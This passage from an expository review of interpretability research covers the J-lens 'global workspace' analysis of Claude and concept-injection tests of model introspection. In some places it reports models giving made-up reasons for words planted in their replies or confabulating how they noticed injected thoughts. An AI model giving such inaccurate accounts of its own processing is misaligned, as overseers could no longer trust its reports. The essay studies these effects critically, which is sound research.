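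An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J_ℓ and so assumes that every layer represents things the same way the final layer does. It works fairly well in late layers but often produces gibberish in earlier ones.

The J-lens gives every token its own vector at each layer, a row of the matrix W_U J_ℓ. A model has more tokens than its residual stream has dimensions, so combinations of these vectors could reproduce almost any activation. The researchers therefore limit the J-space to activations that are sums of positive multiples of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25. To divide an activation, they find the closest such sum and treat the remainder as lying outside the J-space, though the same neurons carry both parts.

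In Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the researchers used for most of the experiments, the J-lens gives sensible words from about a third of the way through the layers until shortly before the end. Even in those layers, the J-space accounts for no more than 10% of the variation in the activations.

### Swapping one concept for another

To swap "Spanish" for "French", the researchers take the J-lens vectors v_s and v_f for the two words. They find the coefficients c_s and c_f for which c_s v_s + c_f v_f comes closest to the activation *h*, and then exchange the coefficients. The new activation is

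h′ = h + (c_s − c_f)(v_f − v_s)

The part of *h* at right angles to both vectors stays the same. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant" in this way, Claude answered that the animal that spins webs has 6 legs.

If "Spanish" and "French" are about equally active, c_s − c_f is close to zero and the swap hardly changes the activation. The concept must therefore have been clearly active along its J-lens vector before the swap for an unchanged answer to be evidence that the model doesn't use that vector.

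### The same information in two roles

The Spanish passage was one of eight, none of which named its own language. Claude had to continue each passage, say whether it switched languages partway through, name its language, or answer a question that depended on the language. The J-lens showed the language's name about equally often in all four tasks, but the swap affected only the last two. With "French" in place of "Spanish", Claude said the passage was in French. Asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. Asked for the currency before the euro, it answered the franc instead of the peseta.

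The swap did not affect the continuation, and Claude still noticed a French sentence inserted into the Spanish passage. If it had detected the sentence by comparing its language with the swapped label, it should have missed the change, because both were French. Across the eight passages, the answers about the language followed the swap on nearly every trial, while continuation and detection were largely unaffected.

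The researchers applied the swap to the question's tokens, so the Spanish words of the passage were still available, and attention heads could retrieve from them what Claude needed to continue in Spanish. They could also have retrieved the language when Claude was asked to name it, but Claude named the swapped-in language instead. The two tasks therefore seem to use different representations, though the experiment does not locate the one that controls which language Claude continues in.

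To continue a text set in narrow columns, a model has to roughly track how many characters a line contains. In one of eleven such passages, Claude broke its lines at about the right column while the J-lens showed no numbers anywhere in the prompt. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, Claude answered "46", and the J-lens showed numbers at twenty positions. When they asked for the first letter of that number, Claude answered "F", and numbers appeared at even more positions, although the answer contained no number.

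The researchers then swapped every number in the forties for the corresponding number in the sixties. Claude's answers changed to "65" and "S", but it broke the line in the same place. The unchanged line break is weaker evidence than the continued Spanish, because the swap had no active number to replace. Claude's ability to break lines correctly without any number appearing in the J-lens is better evidence.

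For parts of speech, the researchers read the J-lens without intervening on the model. When they gave Claude a passage that called for an adjective next, it supplied "unacceptable", but "adjective" was not among the J-lens's top ten tokens at any position. When they asked what part of speech the next word would be, Claude answered "adjective", and related words appeared in the J-lens at three positions in the same passage. They found similar results for tense, British spelling, tone and other properties.

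Gurnee and colleagues conclude that Claude represents and uses the property when answering both questions. But supplying an adjective does not prove that Claude represented the part of speech, just as bringing out its queen early did not prove that Dennett's chess program represented the opening. The line-length case is more convincing because it is hard to see how Claude could break lines in the right place without something like a count.

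The count is a good example of a concept that the model uses without attending to it. The rest of the model can still reach it, because a question was enough to bring a number into the J-space, where Claude could report it or find its first letter.

### Changing the label alone

Karmiloff-Smith thought that children make redescribed copies of their knowledge, and swapping "Spanish" had roughly the effect one would expect from damaging such a copy. However, the changes she described take children months or years, whereas Claude can produce a number for the line length as soon as a question requires one.

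Another experiment separates the label from the underlying representation more directly. The researchers showed Claude some JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was written in Python. The word "python" rose in the J-lens. They also used a probe trained on real Python code, with the probe's J-space part removed. The instruction barely changed this probe's reading, whereas real Python code raised it sharply.

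They repeated this with tense, part of speech and capital letters, using 24 examples of each property. Instructions typically raised the label by several standard deviations but moved the probe's reading by at most about one. Real examples moved the probe's reading by three to six, sometimes without making the label prominent. For example, a past-tense sentence raised the tense probe's reading by six standard deviations while "past" stayed far down the J-lens list.

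The J-lens can therefore show a label when the property is absent, or fail to show it when the property can be read from the activations, so it is risky to treat a word in the J-lens as the model's own way of sorting cases. As with any probe, though, being able to read the property from the activations does not show that Claude uses it.

### Comparing the J-space with the rest of the activation

The J-lens selects vectors by their effect on what a model says, so we should expect changing them to alter what it says. A fairer test starts with a representation found without the lens. Gurnee and colleagues recorded Claude's activations just before it answered "Tell me about" followed by a concept, and subtracted the average for a hundred other concepts. They then split each vector into a J-space part, made of 16 J-lens vectors, and the rest. The J-space part typically accounted for only 6–7%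 of the variance.

In the test, Claude had to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. The researchers tried to replace its choice using either the J-space part of the vector or the rest of it, scaled to the same size. The new item was among Claude's five most likely answers on 59% of trials with the J-space part and 5% with the rest. The 5% fell to zero when the researchers also held the relevant J-lens coordinates at their original values, which prevented later layers from writing the new concept into the J-space.

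They ran a similar test on 90 questions that require an unspoken intermediate step, like the one about the spider. This time they found the vector for each intermediate concept by averaging activations over prompts that implied it in different ways. Swapping the J-space part of the vector changed the answer as intended on 61% of trials, and swapping the rest of the vector did so on 28%. The latter rate fell to 6% when they blocked re-entry into the J-space.

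The method partly guarantees the result for verbal report, because the J-lens picks out directions that make the model say certain words. This objection has less force for two-step reasoning. The vector for "spider" makes Claude more likely to say "spider", yet replacing it changes the number of legs Claude gives. The vector might also have contained some of the answer "8", but swapping the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer did. This suggests that Claude first identifies the spider and then uses it to find the number.

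The fall from 28% to 6% also shows that representations outside the J-space can influence what enters it. The language and line-length experiments did not test this, because the researchers changed only the label and not whatever guided the continuation. Testing it for line length would require altering the count that governs line breaks and asking Claude how long the line is. If both the breaks and the answer changed, Claude would be reporting the count it uses, but if only the breaks changed, it would be counting separately when asked.

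### One concept in many questions

If Claude can process a concept flexibly, it should be able to use that concept to answer more than one kind of question. The researchers tested this by making the same swap in questions about different facts. When they replaced "France" with "China", Claude gave Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language and Asia as the continent. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, argues that Claude cannot be keeping a separate copy of the country for each type of question, because a single edit would then have changed at most one answer.

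That argument is strong for countries, where 42 of 48 swaps produced the intended answer. But the full experiment also covered months, animals and numbers, and only 76 of its 192 swaps succeeded. Doubling the strength of the swap raised the total to 101. At ordinary strength, none of the 48 number swaps worked. Swaps failed most often when the original concept was only weakly active along its J-lens vector, as expected from the formula for the swap. Claude may compute with small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them along directions that don't match the J-lens vectors for number words.

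Some intermediate results behave like inputs to further operations. When Claude works out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens shows 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers. Replacing 21 with 63 made 133 its most likely answer, which is 63 × 2 + 7. Replacing 42 with 63 made it answer 70, which is 63 + 7. Later layers therefore treated 63 differently depending on which intermediate result it replaced.

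The J-lens also showed "doubled" during this calculation. Replacing it with "tripled" changed the answer to 70 (21 × 3 + 7), so interventions could change the operation as well as numbers. But swapping 17 or 4 had almost no effect. Claude therefore seems to do the first addition outside the J-space, where the J-lens would miss it.

### Removing the J-space

The researchers also removed J-space content without replacing it. They deleted the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position over a band of layers, sparing those for words Claude was likely to say next. Deleting vectors over the widest band of layers reduced accuracy on two-step questions from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Claude could still classify the sentiment of a text, find answers in a passage, judge whether sentences were grammatical and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before.

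Other abilities suffered more. The altered Sonnet 4.5 did much worse than an intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller Claude model, on analogies, summaries, translation, trivia questions and sonnets. It did much better on school mathematics problems when it could write out its working than when it had to answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that written steps partly replace the J-space, because the model can read intermediate results back instead of holding them internally.

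Anthropic describes what Claude lost as its "higher-order cognitive functions", but that phrase is too grand for a list that includes translation and trivia. The researchers call processing that does not need the J-space "automatic" and suggest that this independence could define the word. If it did, the claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space would be true by definition. Testing the claim would require deciding beforehand which tasks are automatic, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot yet predict this for an arbitrary task. The language experiment avoids the problem because it compares different uses of the same information.

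### What the lens can miss

The J-lens has one vector for each token, so it has no single vector for a concept whose name takes several tokens. It can show "blackmail" only as fragments such as "black". The researchers tried to overcome this by averaging activations from many passages that lead up to a particular word. They used these vectors to replace "Tchaikovsky" with "Beethoven", which changed Claude's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. However, this method needs a list of words chosen in advance, and it sometimes shows the final answer too early instead of the steps that lead to it.

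The J-lens also lists concepts without showing how they are related. For example, it could list "spider", "legs" and "eight" whether or not Claude has represented that spiders have eight legs.

A deeper limitation is that the J-lens looks only for what a model is disposed to put into words. Karmiloff-Smith's level E1 consists of knowledge that other processes can use but the person cannot state. If a language model had such concepts, the J-lens might miss them and so fail to distinguish them from concepts that no other operation can work on. Other processes in Claude might therefore be able to use the count during line breaking, even though no numbers appear in the J-lens.

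Even when a label enters the J-space, it gives other operations only the result of a classification, as the camera program's label "knight on f3" does. Claude can use "Spanish" to name the language or recall an author without access to the cues it used to recognise Spanish.

An experimenter could test for access to those cues by training a model to recognise an invented language by an unusual feature, such as a particular word ending, without ever describing the feature. The experimenter could then ask the model what distinguishes the language, with no examples in the prompt, and check whether altering its internal representation of the ending changed both the classification and the explanation. The experiments with "Spanish" and "French" changed only the label. They used eight passages, and the line-length experiment used eleven, so these experiments show that such dissociations can occur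 but give little idea of how common they are.

### Dehaene and Naccache's assessment

Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, wrote a commentary on these experiments. They judge that Claude meets their criterion C1, the availability of information to many processes, and see preliminary signs of C2, self-monitoring. They discussed the work with Lindsey before publication, and the Anthropic team added some experiments partly in response, so their commentary is not an independent check.

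One of these experiments tested whether Claude can avoid naming something that a text brings to mind. For example, a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower implies France without naming it. Depending on the instruction, Claude had to name either the implied country or a different one. Removing the J-lens vector for "France" from the early part of the J-space layers hardly affected Claude's ability to name France. But across 63 such items, removing the implied concept's vector made Claude about five times as likely to name that concept when it was supposed to avoid doing so.

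This is better evidence of flexible use than naming France, because Claude had to use the concept to rule out an answer. Removing the vector from later layers instead made Claude less likely to name France under either instruction. The same concept can therefore play different roles in different layers.

The evidence for C2 is much weaker. When the researchers told Claude not to think about a concept while copying a sentence, words beginning with "fail" appeared in the J-lens on 93% of trials and "damn" on 82%. Before the model's final training, the figures were 17% and 30%. Dehaene and Naccache liken this to the way people monitor their errors. However, the forbidden concept appeared on nearly every trial, so there were hardly any successful trials to compare with the failures. The instruction itself may produce these words, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown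 that the failure does.

Dehaene and Naccache also compare the J-space with the human workspace in three other respects, including "ignition". In the brain, information enters the workspace through ignition, a sudden, self-amplifying change from weak local activity to strong, widespread activity. In their commentary, they initially objected that the Anthropic team had not shown anything similar. The team then gave Claude sentences in which one word was a mixture of two country names, and varied the proportions. In early layers, the activations changed gradually with the proportions, but from about the layer where the J-space begins, they switched sharply from one country to the other.

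The neuroscientists welcome this result but think ignition has not yet been fully demonstrated. The part of the activation outside the J-space made the same kind of switch, somewhat later and less sharply, so the switch alone can't show whether information is available to many processes.

The capacity of the J-space is also hard to compare with that of human working memory. About 25 J-lens vectors are typically active at once, while most estimates for human working memory are three or four items, but several vectors can represent one idea. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read were present across the J-space layers, and one or two in any single layer. When it read a list of animals, nearly all 80 soon appeared, including those it had not yet read, presumably because together they represented the category. Silent arithmetic was also harder for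 Claude when it had to keep another concept in mind. The answer appeared in the J-lens on 72% of those trials, compared with 95% when arithmetic was the only silent task.

The third difference is recurrence. Loops between brain areas can keep a thought active, whereas a transformer passes information through its layers once for each token. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that successive layers might partly replace these loops, and that the model forms a loop when it reads back the text it has written. But a calculation within one pass can have only as many steps as there are layers, and written text keeps only what the model puts into words. A model that needed more steps than it has layers to examine one of its concepts would have to write down some of what it found before continuing.

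### Checks outside Anthropic

Anthropic released code for the J-lens and worked with the website Neuronpedia on a demonstration that uses models with public weights. *J-Space* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, applied the lens to a small model of this kind, Google's 34-layer Gemma 3 4B, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The logit lens showed words such as "spider" and "legs" only after layer 26. With the J-lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to layer 24, before words for body parts replaced it at layer 25.

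This reproduces, for only one prompt, the basic finding that the J-lens can reveal an unspoken step earlier than the logit lens. The article did not report swapping "spider" for "ant" in Gemma, so the example does not show whether Gemma used the representation to reach its answer. *J-Space* also cautions that flexible and routine processing are not completely separate, because removing more of the J-space, or removing it from later layers, can make Claude's writing incoherent.

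Other work provides some support for the swaps. Gurnee and colleagues mention that Li and colleagues had earlier used the logit lens to find the unspoken step in two-step questions, and had changed the answers by altering that step. Within Anthropic, swaps on a set of 50 two-step questions succeeded 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5. These results concern reasoning with an intermediate concept. Repeating the line-length experiment on open models would be especially useful, because outside researchers could alter both the count that guides the line breaks and the number the model reports.

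## Experiments that insert a concept and ask the model about it

The researchers who swapped "Spanish" for "French" inside Claude asked it about the passage it had read. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) instead asked Claude models about their own states. He added the representation of a concept such as "bread" to a model's activations, though the text had nothing to do with bread, and asked whether the model detected an injected thought.

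### How concept injection works

The experimenter first needs a vector for the concept. Lindsey usually obtained it in the same way as Gurnee and colleagues, by taking a model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average for other words. For some concepts he used a pair of texts instead. For "all caps", he subtracted the activations for an ordinary text from those for a text in capitals.

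He then told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so on half of the trials. On injection trials, he added a multiple of the vector to the activations, from just before the question to the end of the model's answer. The size of the multiple is the strength of the injection. On control trials, he added nothing.

A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, claimed to detect an injected thought, named the right concept, and made the claim before mentioning the concept. The order matters because the "bread" vector also makes the model likely to write about bread. Once the word is in its answer, the model can infer from the text, as any reader could, that something has pushed it towards the topic. Lindsey saw this happen when he injected "amphitheaters" at a late layer. The model denied detecting anything, wrote that its state felt like its "typical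 amphitheaters", and then corrected itself. When a reply begins with "yes", the preceding text is the same as on a control trial, so the difference in the reply must come from the activations.

Naming the concept would only be weak evidence that the model represents its own state, because a vector for bread could make it complete "I am thinking about" with "bread" without any such representation. It is harder to explain how the vector could make the model claim to have detected an injection, because bread has no obvious connection with that idea.

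Lindsey's definition of introspection is stricter than Comșa and Shanahan's causal definition. The state a model reports must influence the report inside the model, not through text the model has already written, and the model must represent that state as one of its own states. Lindsey acknowledges that his evidence for this last condition is only indirect.

### What Claude reported

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials when Lindsey injected concepts at the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, with a strength of 2 or 4. The released Claude models he tested produced no claims of detecting a thought in 100 control trials.

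After weaker injections, the model usually denied detecting a thought. Stronger ones dominated the answer, as when a model injected with "vegetables" wrote that "fruits and vegetables are good for me". In one failure, a model injected with "ocean" denied detecting a thought but added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed," so the concept had influenced the answer without the model reporting it.

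Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". Opus 4 did about as well, but among the other models, the more capable ones did not consistently do better. Lindsey ran these tests before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, so newer models may have quite different success rates.

The wording of the question also mattered. When Lindsey left out the explanation and asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%. But the model seemed to recognise the concept in only two of the 50 replies.

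An injected vector might simply make a model hallucinate text about the concept. To check this, Lindsey injected a word's vector while the model read an unrelated sentence, then asked it either to repeat the sentence or to say what word it was thinking about. All the models did both well above chance, so they had not confused the injected concept with the words in the sentence. Lindsey does not find this very surprising, since different attention heads could retrieve the two kinds of information.

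### Earlier intentions and instructed control

To test whether a model can recall what it was about to say, Lindsey asked Claude which word a sentence brought to mind, then wrote an unrelated answer, such as "bread", as Claude's reply. When he asked whether it had meant to say that, Claude usually called the word an accident. If he had injected the "bread" vector while Claude read the earlier sentence, it was more likely to say it had meant the word, and it made up a reason. Injecting the vector after the word had no similar effect.

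The model therefore seems to compare the word with a stored record of what it was going to say. This task is closer to ordinary use than answering a question about injected thoughts, because the comparison can help a model notice when someone else has written part of its reply. But the model can make the comparison without representing its intention as an intention, just as the camera program compares its labels without representing them as labels.

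In Opus 4.1, this effect was strongest when Lindsey injected the vector slightly over halfway through the layers. Injecting it at the layer that worked best for detecting injected thoughts had little effect here, which suggests that the two abilities depend on separate mechanisms.

Lindsey also tested whether models can control how active a concept is when told to. He told them to write out a sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums, and measured how similar their activations were to the "aquariums" vector. The concept was more active when he told them to think about it than when he told them not to, though in most models it was somewhat active in both cases. Promising a reward for thinking about aquariums worked about as well as a direct instruction. Mentioning them, as in "I don't often think about aquariums", had much less effect.

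In Opus 4.1, the concept faded by the last layer, so it stayed active without affecting the sentence. This resembles holding something in mind, but Lindsey notes that it may not require introspection. The mechanism that prepares a model to talk about a topic could produce the same result. The task also didn't require the model to do anything else with the concept.

### A signal inside a model that answers "no"

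Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, made the test stricter by removing the injection before asking about it. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 64 layers, and added a concept vector in layers 21 to 42 while the model processed a first exchange with fixed wording. Then they removed the vector and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The model could draw only on what its attention layers had stored from the first exchange.

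The researchers measured the probability that the next word would be "yes" instead of collecting written answers. With a plain description of the experiment, the probability was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. They then added a document that explained how a transformer could retrieve information about its earlier states and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability rose to 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one.

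The logit lens, which decodes intermediate layers as if they were the last, showed that those layers contained information about the injection even when the model was going to answer "no". After an injection, the probability of "yes" began to rise at about layer 48, came close to 100% around layer 60, and fell sharply in the last two or three layers.

Results from other prompts count against the idea that the model learned from the document how to look inside itself. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues scored each prompt by averaging the model's accuracy with and without an injection, so guessing would give 50%. The accurate description plus the document scored 70%, while a vague question about whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", padded with meaningless filler text, scored 84%. Falsely telling the model that the researchers had retrained its weights worked about as well as telling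 it the truth. In Llama-3.3-70B, the explanatory document lowered accuracy from 75% to 38%. The prompt's wording affects whether the signal reaches the answer, but these results don't suggest that the model understands the explanation and applies it to itself.

### A push towards "yes"

Adding a vector might disrupt a model and make it more likely to answer "yes" to any question. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Victor Godet found such a shift in Mistral-22B. The shift was about as large for the question "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" as for the question about injected thoughts. Lindsey had checked for this in Opus 4.1 by injecting his vectors while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answers with "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers.

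But questions with obvious answers are a weak control. In the experiment on Qwen, the rise from 0.8% to 39.9% multiplied the odds of "yes" by about 80. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.001% when asked whether people can breathe underwater without equipment, multiplying those odds by 80 raises the probability to only 0.08%, which would look like no effect.

Questions without a settled answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, are a better test. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked such questions, the probability of "yes" averaged about 50% without an injection, and injection changed it by at most 8 percentage points. A general push toward "yes" strong enough to explain the main result should have changed it much more. However, on questions that the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, injection changed the probability by up to 26 points. With some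 prompts, this change was larger than the change on the question about injection.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, instead measured the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. This ratio reveals changes even when "yes" is very unlikely. Injection in the middle layers often raised it to between 10 and 1,000 times its normal value, even on trials where the model went on to answer "no". For simple questions whose correct answer is "no", injection lowered the ratio, which is good evidence that it does not push the model toward "yes" in general.

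Injection did push models towards answering "yes" to questions that resemble the one about injected thoughts. At many layers, an injected model was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. Even at a setting where these two questions gave different results, Qwen claimed on 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands, and on 16% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to detect an injected thought of its own more often than that, so part of the effect remains after these controls, but the raw detection rate clearly overstates it.

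### The detection circuit

Macar and colleagues used a geometric argument against the simplest version of the "yes" explanation. Suppose a model reports an injection whenever the injected vector *v* points far enough along one "yes" direction *d*, so that v · d exceeds some threshold. The threshold must be positive, because the model answers "no" when nothing is added and v · d is zero. For any two concept vectors *A* and *B*,

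(A − B) · d = −(B − A) · d

so A − B and B − A can't both exceed the threshold. Yet when Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that Google's Gemma 3 27B detected fairly often, both differences triggered detection in 23% of the pairs. A single direction therefore cannot explain the reports.

To find out what detection depends on, they injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of Gemma's 62 layers. The most important component was the part of layer 45 that processes each position separately. Replacing its output with its average from runs without an injection reduced detection from 39% to 24%. They then broke such components down into features, only a few of which are active at a time, and found a two-stage circuit.

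"Gate" features in the later layers promote the answer "No" and are most active when nothing has been injected. "Evidence carriers", which are most common just after the injection layer, respond to injected vectors. Each carrier is sensitive to a particular direction, becomes more active as the injection gets stronger, and slightly suppresses the gates. If the carriers suppress the gates enough, the model stops giving its default answer of "No".

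Interventions support this account. When Macar and colleagues returned the top gates to their normal levels during an injection, detection fell from about 40% to 10%. Setting the gates to their injection levels without injecting anything produced false detections on up to 25% of trials. Removing the evidence carriers' response to an injection roughly doubled the main gate's activity.

The circuit seems to develop in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before post-training, Gemma claimed to detect a thought on 42% of control trials, about as often as on injection trials. Macar and colleagues traced the change more closely in OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers published versions from each stage. Training the model to imitate good answers did not help, but the ability appeared after preference training, which makes the preferred answer in a pair more likely relative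 to the other. When they repeated this training with the preferences shuffled, the model could barely tell injections from controls. They do not know why preference training has this effect, but it evidently works in part by teaching the model to reliably answer "no" when nothing has been injected.

Post-training may also hide some of a model's ability to detect injected concepts. Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that leads it to refuse requests. With a weaker injection, this raised detection from 11% to 64% and false positives from zero to 7%. Gemma may have learned to deny having inner states much as it learned to refuse harmful requests.

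### Noticing a thought without knowing what it is

The detection circuit contributes little to naming the concept. Macar and colleagues tested naming by starting Gemma's reply with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about" and letting it finish the sentence. Gemma named the concept best when they injected it in late layers, whereas detection worked best with injection in middle layers. Returning the gates to normal removed about three-quarters of the detections but reduced correct naming only from 58% to 46%.

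Lederman and Mahowald argue that models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is. When Qwen3-235B claimed to detect a thought but named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time, and "apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess. If the models had partial information about the injected concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because wrong guesses come only from trials on which naming failed, and a model might have good information about some concepts and none about others. The timing of the answers is better evidence. Qwen's wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the reply, while correct names appeared after 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before the reply began, the model detected it about as often, but it mentioned the right concept much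 less often if they had used a later layer. So in many cases the model apparently answers "yes" first, and the continuing injection later makes the right word more likely. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to a claim by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson that people often make up explanations of their own mental processes.

In the experiment on the smaller Qwen model, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues removed the vector before asking the model to identify the concept by its number in a shuffled list of nine. A tendency to say "death" or "truth" would not by itself produce the right number. They read the answer from a late layer, where it conveyed up to 1.66 bits of information about which concept they had injected, out of a possible log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17. The model almost always identified "programming" and never identified "cats" or "bread".

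Lederman and Mahowald reply that this shows only that traces of the concept persist, not that the model recognises them as injected. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues agree and add that the model identified concepts best under a prompt where its detection of injections was no better than chance. But matching a concept to a numbered option is more than a fixed reaction to it. The concept's content was available for a further operation, whether or not the model represented it as part of its own state.

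Gemma's circuit suggests how a model can detect an injection without identifying the concept. Some evidence carriers are specific to a subject, such as one that responds to geological terms when the concept is "granite". The gates combine the carriers' effects into a single signal for or against "No", which doesn't indicate which concept caused it.

### Unusual text and altered activations

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) points out that Lindsey's design cannot show whether a model detects that its activations have been altered or only that its current state is unusual, because both are true on exactly the same trials. The paper adds trials that leave the activations alone and instead state in the prompt that the model is obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had passed the original test, often reported an injected thought on these trials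 too.

That result is partly due to the question, which let the models choose only between reporting an injected thought and reporting none. Singh and colleagues therefore added a third option, that someone had manipulated the text. The models still failed to tell the two kinds of manipulation apart. Llama tended to answer that its activations had been altered, and Qwen that there had been no manipulation.

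This does not prove that the models have no access to their own states. Singh and colleagues concede that a system could monitor its states without knowing where they came from, just as a person can notice a tune in her head without remembering whether she has just heard it. They also could not test Claude, because outsiders cannot alter its activations.

Their more basic objection would apply even to a model that passed. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever the length of its activation vector exceeded a limit. Its reports might be reliable, but it would no more represent its own state than the camera program does when it withholds a label because a score is close to zero. Gemma's circuit is much more complicated, but complexity alone does not make a signal *about* the model's state. The evidence would be better if other processes used the signal as information about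 the model's own processing, for instance to express less confidence in an answer.

### Training models to report their activations

Training can greatly improve detection. Macar and colleagues trained a single vector to make Gemma report injections correctly, and added it to the model's activations on every trial. On 100 concepts not used in training, detection rose by about 75 percentage points, with no false positives. They also describe work by Joshua Fonseca Rivera and David Africa, whose fine-tuned model detected up to 95.5% of injections and named 71.2% of unfamiliar concepts.

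These models learned to handle new concepts in the same task, but this doesn't show that they became better at introspection in general. Macar and colleagues think their vector mainly made Gemma more assertive in its reports. Singh and colleagues leave fine-tuned models out of their tests because training may install a mechanism for only one task. Lindsey's results also suggest that training on one introspective task may transfer poorly to others, since detecting a thought and recalling an intention depended on different layers in Opus 4.1.

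Other researchers have trained models to describe activations in words. In 2025, Adam Karvonen and colleagues introduced Activation Oracles, models that answer questions about activation vectors they receive as input. Also that year, Belinda Li and colleagues fine-tuned models to describe their own internal features and how those features affect one another. Such models can explain their own internals better than other models can, and researchers have used this as evidence of privileged access, meaning access that outsiders lack.

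Singh and colleagues reply that the advantage follows from the architecture. A model can directly interpret a vector taken from its own layers because those layers already work with its activations, while another model represents the same concepts along different directions and must first learn to translate. A model would have this advantage even if it processed the vector exactly like any other activation.

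Given this objection, a model's advantage does not show that it has a special faculty of introspection. The objection matters less to whether a concept can become an object of processing, because that does not depend on how other operations gained access to the representation. However, in these studies, researchers choose a vector and train a model to describe it, much as a programmer might connect a reasoning routine to the chess program's stored offsets. The studies show that such a connection is possible, but not that the model examines its concepts when nobody supplies them.

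A model's report may also match its activations even though the model has no access to them. Li Ji-An and colleagues showed models sentences about everyday actions, with labels calculated from the models' own activations, and the models learned to predict the labels of new sentences. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier could predict the labels as well using only the numbers that represent the input words before the first layer. The models may therefore have worked out the labels from the sentences. Concept injection avoids this problem because the text is the same whether or not the researcher adds a vector.

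### Concepts out of place

An injected concept differs from one in ordinary use because nothing in the text prompts it, and the detection circuit may depend on this mismatch. When a model reads a recipe and its representation of "bread" becomes active, the concept fits the context, so the evidence carriers may have nothing to respond to. If so, a model could detect many injected concepts and still be unable to report the ones it normally uses to sort cases.

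The vector may also be the wrong representation. Lindsey made most of his vectors from the model's activations just before it discussed a concept named in the prompt. A vector for "knight" made this way might represent knights as a topic of conversation but play no part in recognising one on a board. Even if it played both roles, a correct report of an injected thought about knights would reveal nothing about how the model distinguishes a knight from a bishop.

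The same gap appears in the model's reports about the injection. "Injected thought" is itself a category the model uses to sort trials, and researchers partly know how Gemma does this. Evidence carriers suppress the gates until the model stops giving its default answer, "No". When Opus 4.1 explained how it had detected "all caps", it described the thought as "overly intense" and said it stood out unnaturally. Lindsey warns that the model may have made up these details, perhaps because the prompt suggested them. An experimenter could test such explanations in Gemma by changing which evidence carriers respond to an injection and checking whether Gemma's account of how it noticed the thought also changes.
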